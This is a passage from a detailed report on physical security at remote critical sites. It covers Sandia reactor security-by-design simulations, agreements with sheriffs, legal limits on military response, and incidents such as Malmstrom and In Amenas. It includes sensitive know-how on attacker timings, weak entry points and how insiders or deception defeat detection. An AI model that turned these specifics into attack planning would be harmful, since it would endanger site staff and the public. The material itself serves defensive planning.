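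*U.S. Domestic Small Modular Reactor Security by Design* (Evans, Parks and colleagues, 2020) models a plant with four underground reactors, 15 miles outside Portland, Oregon, with no armed responders on site. In the original design, attackers needed about 25 minutes to sabotage a reactor and 12 minutes to wreck the backup batteries, and the probability of interrupting them was zero. Extra walls and double-door traps were not enough, because attackers could still reach the reactors through two weak roll-up doors. The team then put sliding concrete blocks behind those doors, added smoke and slippery liquids inside, and used radar and video to detect attackers farther out. The probability of interruption reached 100 percent for every target only after the team added another wall around the reactors, by which point the reactor attack took 39 minutes.

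That 100 percent depends on knowing the attack and response times very precisely. A reactor attack lasting 28.8 minutes scored zero against the 30-minute response, and one lasting 39 minutes scored 100 percent, as if neither time could vary. With the 30 percent standard deviations used for the data center, the timing terms would be about 0.46 and 0.73.

*U.S. Domestic Microreactor Security-by-Design* (Evans, Neef and colleagues, 2021) did the same for a much smaller reactor. Thicker concrete, hardened doors, an inner corridor and earlier detection lengthened the sabotage attack from 534 to 2,454 seconds and raised the probability of interruption from zero to 99 percent. But in the final above-ground design, attackers could still disable the alarm station and control room in about 21 minutes with no chance of interruption, so nobody at the site could have told the arriving responders what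 was happening.

Even responders who arrived in time could lose. The microreactor team simulated gun battles between the attackers and eight trained responders (seven in the runs against eight attackers). In *U.S. Domestic Small Modular Reactor Security by Design*, Evans, Parks and colleagues (2021) simulated similar battles at the Portland plant, with eight responders arriving after 30 or 60 minutes, and then added two armed guards in hardened positions on site. The table shows how many of 100 simulated attacks the defenders won when the attackers stayed together.

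| Attackers | Microreactor, 30 minutes | Portland plant, 30 minutes | The same, with two guards | Portland plant, 60 minutes | The same, with two guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 98 |
| 5 | 93 | 93 | 97 | 95 | 94 |
| 6 | 85 | 78 | 88 | 85 | 93 |
| 7 | 53 | 65 | 74 | 67 | 89 |
| 8 | 31 | 41 | 61 | 59 | 87 |

Against eight attackers, the microreactor's defense succeeds 31 percent of the time, although the responders almost always arrive before the attackers finish. By then the attackers hold good positions inside, and the responders have to enter through the door the attackers broke. The Portland study says the usual practice is to send three responders for each attacker, which would mean 24 people here, but that local police may not be able to provide that many.

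The responders often did better when they arrived after an hour than after half an hour. With only 100 runs each, a difference of two or three wins means little, but the difference between 59 and 41 is probably real. The study's explanation is that in the 60-minute runs the attackers could leave some members on guard while others broke through barriers, so eight responders might meet two of them at a time. These results don't justify a slower response. The attackers had to wreck several systems to cause a radiation release, and according to the study's summary they had usually destroyed most of them by the time the later responders stopped them. An owner who cares about losing even one of those systems would count many of these wins as defeats.

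Sandia's assumptions are also too optimistic for most rural counties. A county with two deputies on duty is very unlikely to get eight trained people to a site together in 30 minutes, and even an hour is much shorter than the security bounding times that NRC staff proposed for police help at reactors.

Sandia later changed its advice. Evans and McCullough (2025), in *Security-by-Design*, redesigned the Portland plant around an onsite force and concluded that this was the best option for both security and cost. In a tabletop exercise, four armed responders on each shift, firing through ports in the walls, defeated eight attackers without a casualty. Guards in an earlier layout, posted in enclosures at the building's corners, had lost to the same number. Security equipment cost $6.7 million for the onsite design and $6.0 million for the offsite design, but the offsite figure left out that design's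 concrete barriers. The onsite design needed 48 full-time security staff, compared with 76 for the offsite design.

The staffing comparison includes 40 armed responders among those 76 people, ten on every shift, so it shows that an owner saves nothing by hiring a dedicated force and keeping it offsite. If the sheriff supplied the responders free, the owner would employ 36 people, twelve fewer than with the onsite force, but would give up control over whether ten responders, or any, were available.

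### When the numbers fail

If a site's result is as poor as the hypothetical data center's, its owner can detect attackers earlier, delay them longer, put a small armed force on site, or make the target less useful to them.

Earlier detection is often the cheapest improvement, but it rarely adds enough time. In Sandia's Portland study, radar and video that spotted people 200 to 300 meters out added 100 seconds of warning. At the data center, the same gain would raise the timing term from 0.06 to 0.09. A camera five miles up the access road might add seven or eight minutes and raise it to about 0.28, but only if someone recognizes the vehicle as a threat and the police set out at once.

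Adding delay can solve the problem if the owner can afford it. The data center needs 33 more minutes, and a hardened inner door in the military standard's example lasts two to four minutes, so the owner would need about eight to sixteen more doors in a row. Smoke and slippery liquids are more efficient because they slow every task attackers must do beyond that point. In Sandia's figures, the two together increase the time needed to get through a door from 30 seconds to 76. They also hinder responders, so the police may need a separate entrance, and an accidental release could endanger staff.

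Barriers also have to be equally strong on every route. When the microreactor's designers reinforced the doors, the modeled attackers went through the walls. Building underground helps because it leaves fewer ways in. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Microreactor SeBD Recommendations for Domestic and Intl Deployments* (2026), it also provides more room for barriers and can reduce the number of responders a site needs. With similar barriers, putting the microreactor below ground increased the attack time from 41 to 57 minutes. Building underground and choosing a site closer to the responders are both much easier before construction than after.

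Even a small onsite force can help defeat a larger group of attackers. In the Portland simulations, two guards raised the defenders' wins against eight attackers from 41 to 61 with a 30-minute response, and from 59 to 87 with a 60-minute response. The guards shot some of the attackers and delayed the rest until help came. They were armed and in hardened positions, and an unarmed guard at a reception desk would not have the same effect. Staffing two armed, hardened posts takes at least nine full-time employees.

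The remaining choice, and the only one that still works when every deputy is busy, is to make the target useless so that attackers gain little. If thieves want the data on a server, the owner can encrypt it, keep the keys elsewhere and have the machines erase their working copies when someone confirms an intrusion. Erasure takes seconds, so the deputy's 25 minutes no longer matter for that kind of theft. It doesn't protect the equipment, and a mistaken alarm could shut down customers' services. Against sabotage, the owner can keep spare capacity at another site, or put backup systems in separate rooms so that attackers have to break into each one.

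### What the formula leaves out

EASI analyzes one route at a time and, as Sasser notes, does not identify which routes to examine. A planner who analyzes the front gate but overlooks the loading dock could therefore wrongly conclude that the site is protected. Sasser also assumes that the responders can at least delay the attackers until more help arrives. A planner who enters the first deputy's arrival time is assuming that one person with a rifle can do this.

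The formula works poorly for insiders. A technician with a valid badge can pass through every barrier without setting off an alarm, and may reach the target before doing anything suspicious. By then only a few seconds of delay remain, and no police response is fast enough. Background checks and a rule that nobody works alone on critical equipment reduce this risk more than extra deputies do.

Deception makes the formula's inputs unreliable. A guard may open the gate for attackers in a contractor's van, and a detection probability measured against fence climbers doesn't apply to them. The formula also treats the response time as independent of the attackers, but they may lengthen it by blocking the road or, as Evans warns, causing accidents on it.

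The multi-sensor formula has a related weakness, because it treats each alarm's chance of getting through as independent of the others. If someone has cut the phone cable, as at Metcalf, all the alarms fail together. A computer intrusion could also disable all the sensors at once. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) pointed out that earlier methods assessed cyber and physical security separately and so did not cover hackers who disable a sensor before a break-in. *Cyber Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2026) describes an exercise on a combined attack that Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory have since developed.

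The formula largely does not apply to attacks from outside the fence. Someone who shoots at a transformer from a hillside or flies a drone over the wall bypasses the barriers, so the planner should count the barriers' delay as zero. The damage may be complete before anyone has identified what caused the first alarm. Spare parts, shielding around the equipment, and walls that block the line of sight can reduce the harm, but the planner has to assess them separately because none of them changes how quickly the police arrive.

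## Writing an agreement with police

The response times in a site's calculations depend on people the owner doesn't employ, so the owner needs to agree on those times with the police and be told when they change. The two sides usually record this in a memorandum of understanding, a typically non-binding statement of what a site and a responding agency expect of each other.

A dispatcher should be able to read the whole agreement in a few minutes. Maps, phone numbers and response times belong in annexes, which the parties can update without re-signing the agreement. The sample wordings below are for the hypothetical pumping station and its county sheriff. A lawyer should check any real version, because police powers and liability vary by state.

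### Who comes, and on whose call

| Clause | Weak wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and jurisdiction | "Local law enforcement will respond to emergencies at the facility." | "The Sheriff has primary responsibility for the Site, both gates and the access road. The State Police will send troopers when the Sheriff's dispatcher asks. The Sheriff, the State Police, the dispatch center and the Owner have all signed." |
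| Trigger and authentication | "The Owner will notify police of any security incident." | "The control room will call the dispatcher's direct line when it sees a weapon, or anyone inside the inner fence whom it cannot identify. The caller will give this month's code word. If the caller cannot, the dispatcher will send a deputy anyway and ring the control room back. Nobody may cancel the response by phone." |
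| Numbers and times | "Police will respond as quickly as possible with appropriate resources." | "On the last twenty urgent calls near the Site, the first deputy arrived within 19 minutes of the call half the time, and within 41 minutes nine times in ten. The Sheriff expects to have eight officers with rifles at the gate within 90 minutes. These are estimates." |

The dispatch center should also sign, because it often belongs to a separate agency and its staff have to carry out the first part of the agreement. Any neighboring agency the plan relies on should sign too, or the sheriff should attach the mutual aid arrangement that covers it.

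Authentication protects the site against two kinds of false call. Someone might report a fake attack to draw deputies away from a real one, or phone to say that a real alarm was a mistake. The second is worse for the site, and a captured guard could make that call with the right code word, so a deputy should see the site before anyone cancels the response. A frightened guard may also forget the code word, but that must not delay the first car.

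A county's lawyer will probably strike out any promise to arrive within a fixed time, because no sheriff can guarantee that. The county can more easily agree to an estimate based on records, and the planner can use that estimate directly in the calculation. The estimate should give separate times for first arrival and effective arrival and state which event they are measured from.

### At the gate and inside

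| Clause | Weak wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Police and site security will coordinate." | "The senior deputy at the Site commands all armed responders until handing over to the tactical team's commander. The Owner's shift supervisor will stay with the commander and decides whether to shut down equipment." |
| Use of force | "All parties will use appropriate force." | "Officers follow state law and their own agency's policy, and the Owner will not direct their use of force. Guards will wear the vests shown in Annex B and will lower their weapons when an officer tells them to." |
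| Site hazards | "The Owner will inform police of hazards." | "The dispatcher and every patrol car will carry the hazard map in Annex C. An engineer who can cut the power section by section will answer the number on it at any hour. Officers will stay out of the switchyard until the engineer confirms that it is dead." |
| Access and keys | "The Owner will provide access as needed." | "A lockbox at each gate holds keys, two access cards and floor plans. Every patrol car carries the lockbox key. The Owner will test both boxes on the first Monday of each month." |
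| Communications | "The parties will maintain communications." | "The control room will speak to deputies on County Channel 4, with a satellite phone as backup. The parties will test both monthly, including from inside the pump house." |

A guard with a rifle looks much like an attacker to a deputy from the next county, so identifying vests for guards may be the most important part of the use-of-force clause. The agreement also can't give officers powers they don't already have. In Tennessee v. Garner (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the person threatens serious harm to someone. A planner therefore shouldn't assume that deputies would fire on an unarmed saboteur running away from the pumps.

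A locked fence kept the first officers out at Metcalf. Federal regulations (eCFR) require nuclear reactor owners to have procedures that give emergency personnel prompt access. Owners may admit police on official duty without searching them. They must also have a two-way radio or microwave link to the local police, in addition to a telephone, and both of the plant's alarm stations must be able to use the link. The June 2026 proposal would replace the link requirement with a general duty to stay in contact with offsite resources. Other sites would do better to copy the existing rule, since the attackers at Metcalf cut the phone cables before they started shooting.

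### Information, evidence and money

| Clause | Weak wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | "The parties will share relevant information." | "The Sheriff will tell the Owner's security manager within a day about threats, break-ins or drone sightings within ten miles. The Owner will give the dispatcher live video during an incident. If anyone requests the annexes under the public records law, the Sheriff will tell the Owner before releasing them." |
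| Evidence | "The Owner will preserve evidence." | "The Owner will save all video, alarm and gate records from the previous seven days. It will leave damaged equipment alone until the lead investigator releases it, unless waiting would endanger people or the town's water. The investigator will aim to release the pumps within six hours." |
| Cost and liability | "Each party is responsible for its own actions." | "The Sheriff does not charge for emergency response. The Owner will pay deputies' overtime for exercises, up to 200 hours a year. Each party insures its own people, and the Owner also covers injuries from hazards it failed to disclose. Nothing here waives any immunity." |

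An agreement with a sheriff may be a public record, and one that lists response times and weak points would be useful to an attacker. The parties should find out which public-records exemptions their state allows before they write anything down, and keep the sensitive parts in the annexes.

The evidence clause settles in advance a dispute between investigators, who will want the damaged pumps left untouched, and the owner, who will want a repair crew to start on them immediately. Overtime pay for exercises is modest and easy to explain, but larger payments, such as those data center owners make to counties, raise separate questions.

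### Keeping the agreement accurate

| Clause | Weak wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | "The parties may conduct joint training." | "Each year the parties will hold one night drill, and the tactical team will search the pump house once. The Owner will record when the first and eighth officers reach the gate and send every party a list of problems within 30 days." |
| Review date | "This agreement remains in effect until terminated." | "This agreement ends on March 31 each year unless all parties sign again. They will also meet within 30 days of a new sheriff taking office." |
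| Notice when capability falls | "The parties will notify each other of significant changes." | "The duty sergeant will tell the control room whenever fewer than two deputies are on patrol, or fewer than eight members of the tactical team are available. The Owner will then bring in two armed guards until the sergeant reports that numbers have recovered. The Owner will tell the sergeant when cameras or fence alarms fail." |

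The notice clause is the most valuable because without notice the owner can't know when to bring in the extra guards. It is also the clause a sheriff is most likely to refuse. A busy sergeant may not want another call to make, and a sheriff may not want a private company to know how few deputies are on patrol. A reasonable compromise would be a monthly staffing report, with immediate notice only when the tactical team is unavailable.

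### What the rules require

Few of these clauses are compulsory, even at nuclear sites.

| Rule | Sites covered | What the owner must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.55(k)(9) | Nuclear power reactors | Keep current agreements with police, as far as practicable, that include estimated response times and capabilities | In force. The June proposal would renumber it and keep the wording. |
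| 10 CFR 73.67(d)(2)(viii) | Sites with moderate-risk nuclear material | The same, plus give police information about the site and offer them periodic training | Proposed in June 2026 and not final by late October |
| 10 CFR 37.45 | Hospitals, companies and laboratories with larger radioactive sources | Coordinate with local police at least every 12 months | The NRC proposed a three-year interval in April 2026 and planned a final rule for November 23. |
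| CIP-014 | The most critical transmission substations | Include police contact and coordination information in the security plan | Federal regulators approved version 4 in September 2026. The police requirement is essentially unchanged. |

The reactor rule requires estimates but does not require a minimum number of officers, a named team or notice when a team shrinks. Its main check is an audit at least every 24 months, in which people independent of the security managers must review the program, including the commitments police have made. The June proposal would keep the audit but let owners set the interval according to how much each element matters to safety. Separate rules for spent fuel stores require documented liaison with police or another response force, and reviewers must verify that liaison every 24 months.

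The rules on FindLaw require some nuclear facilities to list the available police agencies in their contingency plans, along with each agency's capabilities and criteria for responding. The plans must also describe the main and alternate entry routes for police and the points where responders will gather. Any remote site could use these requirements as a checklist for its annexes.

"Moderate-risk material" includes some of the more highly enriched fuel that new reactor designs need. The current rules for it date from 1979. Under the June text, the owner would have to delay a large theft long enough for responders to hinder the thieves and help recover the material, so the estimated times in the agreement would affect the design of the barriers. Existing sites that already comply would not have to change anything. In October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor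 Designs OK’d* that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order that led to the June proposal.

Part 37 covers about 80,000 quantities of radioactive material in medicine, industry and research. States regulate many of the sites that hold this material under their own versions of the rule. Minnesota Rules' *Local Law Enforcement Agency (LLEA) Coordination* requires owners to describe the facility, the material and the security measures to police, and to coordinate with them on responding to threats, including any armed response. Public.Law's *OAR 333-125-0125* requires owners in Oregon to notify the regulator within three business days if the police decline to take part or have not replied within 60 days. This is a good requirement because someone other than the owner then knows that there is no agreement.

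The NRC (2026) argued in April that once an owner has documented its efforts to coordinate with police, annual coordination is unnecessary unless conditions change. An owner would still have to contact the police early if a change to the facility made the material more vulnerable. A new sheriff, a merged dispatch center or a smaller tactical team would not trigger this requirement, because none of these is a change to the facility. The NRC asked the public what the interval should be. Three years is too long for a site that depends on a small sheriff's office, because at the rate the smallest offices lost officers in 2020, more than a quarter of the deputies who knew about the site could leave between meetings.

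The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that supports advanced reactors, listed November 23, 2026 as the planned publication date for the final rule. Before skipping a yearly meeting, owners should check whether the NRC met that date and whether their state has changed its rule. The same proposal would end the requirements for backup communications and a separate alarm maintenance and testing program. The NRC considers both unnecessary because owners must still be able to detect a theft and respond to it.

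CIP-014 is the weakest of the four on police. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the first version in November 2014, the year after Metcalf, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog. The standard covers only substations whose loss could destabilize the grid or set off cascading failures. A presentation by Texas RE, which enforces grid standards in most of Texas, shows that version 3 requires security plans to include measures to deter, detect, delay and respond to attacks. It also requires "law enforcement contact and coordination information", which an owner could arguably provide with a page of phone numbers.

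CIP-014-4 mostly changes how owners identify critical substations, according to FERC's *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), by Ontario's grid operator, IESO, describes the security plan requirements as unchanged in substance. *Physical Security*, Mejia's article for Texas RE, recommends coordinating with local police and exercising the plan, but only as good practice.

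### Why a signature is not a guarantee

Most memorandums state that they are not contracts, and police agencies would seldom sign them if they were. Even a paid contract for dedicated deputies does not guarantee that they will be there when needed. If the sheriff sends them to a more urgent call, the owner may get some money back, but a court is very unlikely to order them to the pumping station that night.

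In many states the county board sets the sheriff's budget but can't decide where deputies go, so a promise from the board may not bind the sheriff. Most sheriffs face election every four years. A new sheriff may have no interest in keeping a predecessor's agreement with a private company, and may replace the tactical commander who also signed it and knew the buildings.

US courts rarely make police pay damages for failing to protect a particular person. In Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales (2005), Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, and Colorado law directed police to enforce such orders. He took their three daughters one evening in 1999. Gonzales contacted the police repeatedly over more than five hours, but they made no serious effort to find him, and he killed the girls. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against Gonzales. It found that the law still left police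 with discretion, despite its mandatory wording, and that she had no personal right to enforcement protected by the Constitution's due process clause. A memorandum about protecting a pumping station will not create such a right when a court order backed by a statute did not.

The decision concerned only the federal Constitution, and the Court said that states could create their own remedies. Federal courts also recognize a duty to people in custody, and many allow some claims when officials have made a danger worse, but neither exception is likely to help a company whose pumps have been broken.

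State law matters more, but it usually starts from the principle that police owe their duty to the public as a whole. In Warren v. District of Columbia (1981), officers answering a call about a break-in knocked on the door, got no answer and left while the attackers were still inside. The victims could not sue. New York allows an exception if police promised to act, knew that inaction could cause harm, dealt directly with the victim and led the victim to rely on the promise. In Cuffy v. City of New York (1987), a family lost under this test because they stayed in their home after they could see that the promised help had not come.

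An owner might try to use a written agreement as evidence of such a promise, which is partly why county lawyers add disclaimers. Cuffy suggests that this would often fail. An owner whose own drills show deputies arriving late can hardly claim to have relied on them to arrive in time. Even a successful lawsuit would only bring compensation years after the attack.

### What an agreement still achieves

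The lack of a legal guarantee matters less if the agreement is mainly a way to prepare. Police can still face discipline, angry voters and bad publicity for ignoring an emergency, and most officers want to help. But they lack information about the site and an advance decision about whom to call. The NRC similarly describes coordination as a way for police to learn the facility's layout, for both sides to confirm what response to expect and when, and for them to communicate better in an emergency.

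Without an agreement, the deputy reaches the pumping station at 2:16, sees four armed people and asks for more officers, who assemble by 2:45. If an agreement requires the dispatcher to call those officers as soon as the guard reports weapons, at 2:04, they start 12 minutes sooner and could be ready by 2:33. The attackers finish at 2:20, so the owner still needs at least 13 more minutes of delay, plus some margin in case the response is slower. The agreement cuts the extra delay needed from 25 minutes to 13, which could greatly reduce the amount of concrete the owner needs.

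Negotiating the agreement also reveals problems with the plan. A sheriff who won't commit to an arrival time in writing may think the plan is unrealistic. It is much better for the owner to learn that before designing the walls.

### Agreements with police abroad

In some countries, the owner of a mine or pipeline has to worry that the police protecting it will beat protesters or shoot trespassers while using the company's vehicles and fuel. To address this problem, the US and British governments, oil and mining companies and human rights groups agreed on the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights in 2000. Companies that follow them are expected to assess the human rights record of the forces that protect them, encourage officers to use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat, and report credible allegations of abuse. They are also expected to use their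 influence to keep people credibly implicated in abuses away from their sites.

The initiative publishes model clauses that companies can adapt for agreements with government forces. A usable clause, written in the spirit of the Principles, might read: "The police commander will not assign anyone credibly implicated in abuses to the Site. The Company will report every allegation to the ministry's inspector within two days, and may withhold vehicles, fuel and payments until the inspector has investigated." A clause stating only that "the police will respect human rights" would be weak.

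That last sentence gives the company some leverage, though using it may leave the site unprotected. A government can also refuse the clause, and the company cannot discipline an officer. The Principles encourage companies and governments to make security arrangements public where safety allows, whereas US owners tend to keep theirs private. A sensible compromise is to publish the rules on conduct and complaints and keep response times confidential. Agreements with armies need further safeguards.

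### Signs of a paper agreement

A reviewer can usually tell within an hour whether anyone uses the agreement.

- *Nobody signed the renewal.* The owner emailed a new draft two years ago and took silence for consent. Oregon's 60 days is a good limit, after which the owner should plan as though the police had declined.
- *The text mentions "tactical support" but names no team.* The reviewer should ask which unit that means, then ask its commander whether he or she has heard of the site.
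- *There are no times,* or there is a single time with no starting point and no records behind it.
- *There has been no exercise.* "We have a great relationship with the sheriff" is not a substitute for a date, an attendance list and a record of what went wrong.
- *The night dispatcher has never seen it.* With the supervisor's permission, the reviewer can phone the dispatch center at 3 a.m. and ask what the dispatcher would do if the pumping station reported four people with rifles.

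## Relying on soldiers

A private owner in the United States has no right to call in soldiers, and an agreement with a base commander can't create one. A nearby army base may still appeal to an owner if the sheriff has two deputies on duty and the tactical team needs ninety minutes to assemble, because soldiers come in greater numbers, with heavier weapons and their own helicopters. But federal law limits what most soldiers may do to civilians, and the officials who can lift those limits have usually taken hours or days to act.

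### What the law allows

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it. Arresting saboteurs at a pumping station, or searching the station for them, is law enforcement, so soldiers from a nearby base can't do either without such authorization. Courts rarely punish violations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018), compliance ordinarily results from the military's own restraint. A commander will probably want a lawyer's opinion before sending anyone.

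The act leaves troops free to fight a foreign enemy, so an attack by another country's armed forces, like the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers, would be a military matter from the start. Armed intruders of unknown origin would look like criminals, and the police would be in charge until someone established that they were a foreign enemy. The Congressional Research Service notes in a shorter version of the same report that the act covers the National Guard only when it is in federal service, so Guard troops under a governor's command can do things that federal soldiers can't.

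| Route | Who must ask | Who decides | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Guard under state control | Usually the sheriff or county, through the state's emergency agency | The governor | Los Angeles riots, 1992: about 17 hours from the governor's order to the first troops on the streets |
| National Guard in federal service | Nobody | The president | Los Angeles, 2025: the first troops arrived the morning after the order, which a court later ruled illegal |
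| Insurrection Act | The state's legislature or governor under one provision; nobody under the others | The president | Los Angeles, 1992: more than a day from the governor's request |
| Immediate response authority | A civil authority, such as a sheriff or mayor | The local military commander | Oklahoma City bombing, 1995: the same day, for rescue, medical and bomb-disposal help |
| Nuclear materials law | The attorney general | The defense secretary, after both agree that there is an emergency | No publicly known use against an attack on a site |

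Immediate response authority looks the most promising, because it lets a local commander act without waiting for approval from Washington. Its purpose is "to save lives, prevent human suffering, or mitigate great property damage" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2020). Ordinary requests for military help must be in writing and include a commitment to repay the cost, but the Department of Defense (2010) exempts immediate response from both rules. The commander must review the need for help within 72 hours.

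Under the same directive, this authority does not permit soldiers to use compulsory power over civilians. A commander could send medics, floodlights and a bomb-disposal team to the pumping station, but not a platoon to fight the four people inside it. The request would also have to come from the sheriff, because a private company is not a civil authority. An owner near a base should give the sheriff a list of equipment the base could lend and the duty officer's phone number, but should not count on soldiers to interrupt an attack.

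Soldiers may do much more under the nuclear materials law. Congress created it in *Public Law 97-351* (1982), and the current text in the U.S. Code applies despite the Posse Comitatus Act. If the attorney general and the defense secretary agree that there is an emergency, troops may make arrests and conduct searches and seizures. An emergency must involve a serious threat to the country's interests that civilian police cannot deal with. A parallel law, the U.S. Code's *Emergency situations involving weapons of mass destruction*, also requires a request for military help and a joint finding of an emergency.

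Two cabinet members are unlikely to reach that finding in the first hour of an attack, and the specialized units they would want to send may be half a continent away. The law is better suited to searching for stolen material than to saving a reactor's cooling pumps. It does not help protect substations or data centers, because they have no nuclear material.

The Insurrection Act is much broader. It lets the president use troops against rebellions and some obstructions of federal law, in certain cases without a state's consent. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein 2022) calls the Act vague and rarely used, and says it gives the president broad but not unlimited power. *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai 2026) argues from the drafting history that the Act limits the president substantially. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the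 Military that Work* (McCord 2026) proposes replacing the current laws with a single statute that courts could enforce. However broad the president's powers are, four people with rifles at a pumping station are not an insurrection, and no owner's plan should depend on the president treating them as one.

Courts have also recently limited the president's use of the National Guard. In 2025 the president called Guard troops into federal service over the objections of several governors, under a law that applies when he cannot execute federal law "with the regular forces". Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Court voted 6–3 to leave in force a judge's order blocking the deployment there. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, and that the law therefore probably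 applies only where the military could legally enforce the law. HSToday's *Supreme Court Blocks National Guard Deployment to Chicago* quotes the majority as calling such circumstances "exceptional".

That ruling was preliminary, and legal scholars cited by Just Security think the president could still try to invoke the Insurrection Act or claim an inherent constitutional power. In October 2026 a federal appeals court held that the Los Angeles deployment had also been illegal (Somin 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). The administration had defended these deployments largely as protection for federal buildings and officers, an argument that would be weaker for a private company's building.

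Approving a deployment can take longer than moving the soldiers, even when the law is clear. On January 6, 2021, the chief of the US Capitol Police asked for the District of Columbia's National Guard at 1:49 p.m. The armory is about two miles from the Capitol, but the troops arrived after 5 p.m. because the Pentagon took more than three hours to approve the request and pass on the order.

### The Guard at nuclear plants after 2001

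Soldiers are more useful if they arrive before the attack. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several governors posted National Guard troops outside nuclear plants to supplement the plants' own guards. Modern Power Systems reported that 13 of the 31 states with nuclear plants used the Guard at least temporarily, and that patrols in Missouri and some other states began the same day as the attacks. Physics Today's *Security at US Nuclear Power Plants Boosted After Terrorist Attacks* put the number of states at ten in early November and described the contingents as small.

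A month after the September 11 attacks, New York's governor called for National Guard troops at the state's nuclear plants, though he said there was no specific threat. GlobeSt's *Pataki Calls for National Guard Troops at State's Nuclear Plants* (2001) reported that soldiers from a brigade in Syracuse were due at the plants by 9 a.m. on a Saturday and would stay as long as necessary. They would add to existing security and relieve the state and local police who had patrolled the plants since September 11. At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, a sheriff's deputy and a highway patrol car were also on the road outside before the state sent the Guard (The Vicksburg Post's *National Guard headed to Grand Gulf*). The police provided the first reinforcements, and soldiers took over when the police could no longer spare the officers.

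The states could do this again when the danger rose. KSL's *Americans Batten Down Under Tightened Security* reported that at the start of the Iraq war in 2003, Guard troops with M-16 rifles patrolled the country's largest nuclear plant, in the Arizona desert, around the clock. Paul Leventhal, who led an advocacy group on nuclear proliferation, had wanted to go much further. The Southeast Missourian's *Nuclear plants hurry to tighten security* quoted his call for the Guard at all 103 commercial reactors, followed by other troops with anti-aircraft weapons.

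These deployments avoided the two main problems with relying on soldiers. The governors controlled the troops, so the Posse Comitatus Act did not apply, and the troops were already at the site, so they would not have had to drive there during an attack. The deployments are evidence that a state can post soldiers at a private site, but no attack tested whether the soldiers could defend it.

Guarding a site with soldiers also takes many people. Keeping ten soldiers on duty in twelve-hour shifts takes 20 people a day, or 28 if each works five days out of seven. Guard members have civilian jobs, and some are police officers, so mobilizing a unit can take deputies off the roads around the site it is protecting. A governor might accept that for a few nuclear plants in a national emergency, but would find it hard to justify for every substation and data center in the state.

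An owner who wants this kind of help should count on it only when there is warning of an attack. The state's emergency agency and the Guard can decide in advance which posts the soldiers would take, whose radios they would use, where they would sleep and who would tell them when they may shoot. The owner should also ask what kind of warning would persuade the governor to send them, because only the usual guards and deputies will be available if an attack comes without warning.

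### The Air Force's missile fields

The US Air Force can legally defend its nuclear missiles because they are its own property, but it has the same problem with distance as any rural owner. It keeps about 400 of them in underground silos, normally unattended, scattered across farms and ranches in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado. The missile field around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana alone covers about 13,800 square miles, an area larger than Maryland.

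The Air Force arranges its responders in layers. Each underground launch control center is responsible for ten missiles, and a small team of armed airmen lives in the building above it. When a sensor trips at a silo, a controller in that building sends a team by road to find out why. Other teams patrol the field, escort maintenance crews and guard silos whose alarms have failed. If the intruders are more than these airmen can handle, a tactical force flies out from the main base by helicopter.

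This is a better arrangement than most rural sites have, because the nearest responders live among the silos and don't have to handle ordinary police calls. It also depends heavily on how long the silo can delay attackers. A silo is mostly buried concrete and steel, with closures that take a long time to open even for crews who have the codes. Attackers who got through the fence would still need a long time to reach a warhead, so responders can reach a silo in time even when the same response would be too slow for an ordinary server hall.

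For decades the helicopter was the weak part. The Air Force used UH-1N Hueys, which entered service around 1970, and its commanders told Congress that the Huey could not carry enough armed airmen far enough or fast enough. In 2014, after an outside review found years of neglect in the nuclear forces, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel promised to replace the Hueys. The Air Force chose Boeing's MH-139 in 2018, and Malmstrom received its first one in 2024. During development, the Pentagon's testing office raised concerns about the MH-139's cabin layout and restrictions on takeoffs.

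The Air Force says its new helicopter flies about 50 percent faster than the old one. If the old one cruised at 100 miles an hour, it would reach a silo 100 miles away in an hour, and the new one would take 40 minutes. Waking the crew, loading the airmen and starting the engines would add to both times. A sheriff who offers a helicopter as part of a site's response should be able to say how long the flight and each of these steps would take.

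In an August 2013 drill at Malmstrom that simulated the capture of a silo, the security force failed to retake it quickly enough, and the base failed its inspection. It passed a second test two months later. An internal Air Force review, which the Associated Press obtained and described the following year, blamed the failure on a lack of realistic practice at recapturing a weapon, which faster transport would not have fixed. The airmen guarded silos full time and had the legal authority, the weapons and a single chain of command, but they had not practiced enough to retake the silo in time.

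### In Amenas, Algeria, 2013

In some countries the army routinely protects private sites. The In Amenas gas plant lies in the Sahara, about 50 kilometers from the town it is named after and 78 from the Libyan border. Algeria's state energy company, Sonatrach, ran it with BP and the Norwegian company Statoil, now called Equinor. According to the NZ Herald, the companies handled security inside the fence, using barriers, unarmed guards and control of the gates, while the army handled everything outside. Paramilitary police called gendarmes lived about 500 yards away.

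On January 16, 2013, 32 attackers with links to al-Qaeda drove in from the desert. The account below combines the findings of Statoil's investigation, as reported by UPI (2013), with those of a British coroner, as reported by Energy Voice. Some times and the events of the last three days come from Keenan's *Report on In Amenas* (2016). Keenan also argues that Algerian intelligence was behind the attack, a theory that is disputed.

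| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| January 16, 5:45 a.m. | One of the entrances is open, as it is for half an hour every morning |
| 5:47 | Attackers fire on a bus leaving for the airport with an escort of gendarmes |
| Within a few minutes | Attackers enter the living quarters and the gas processing area, three kilometers apart |
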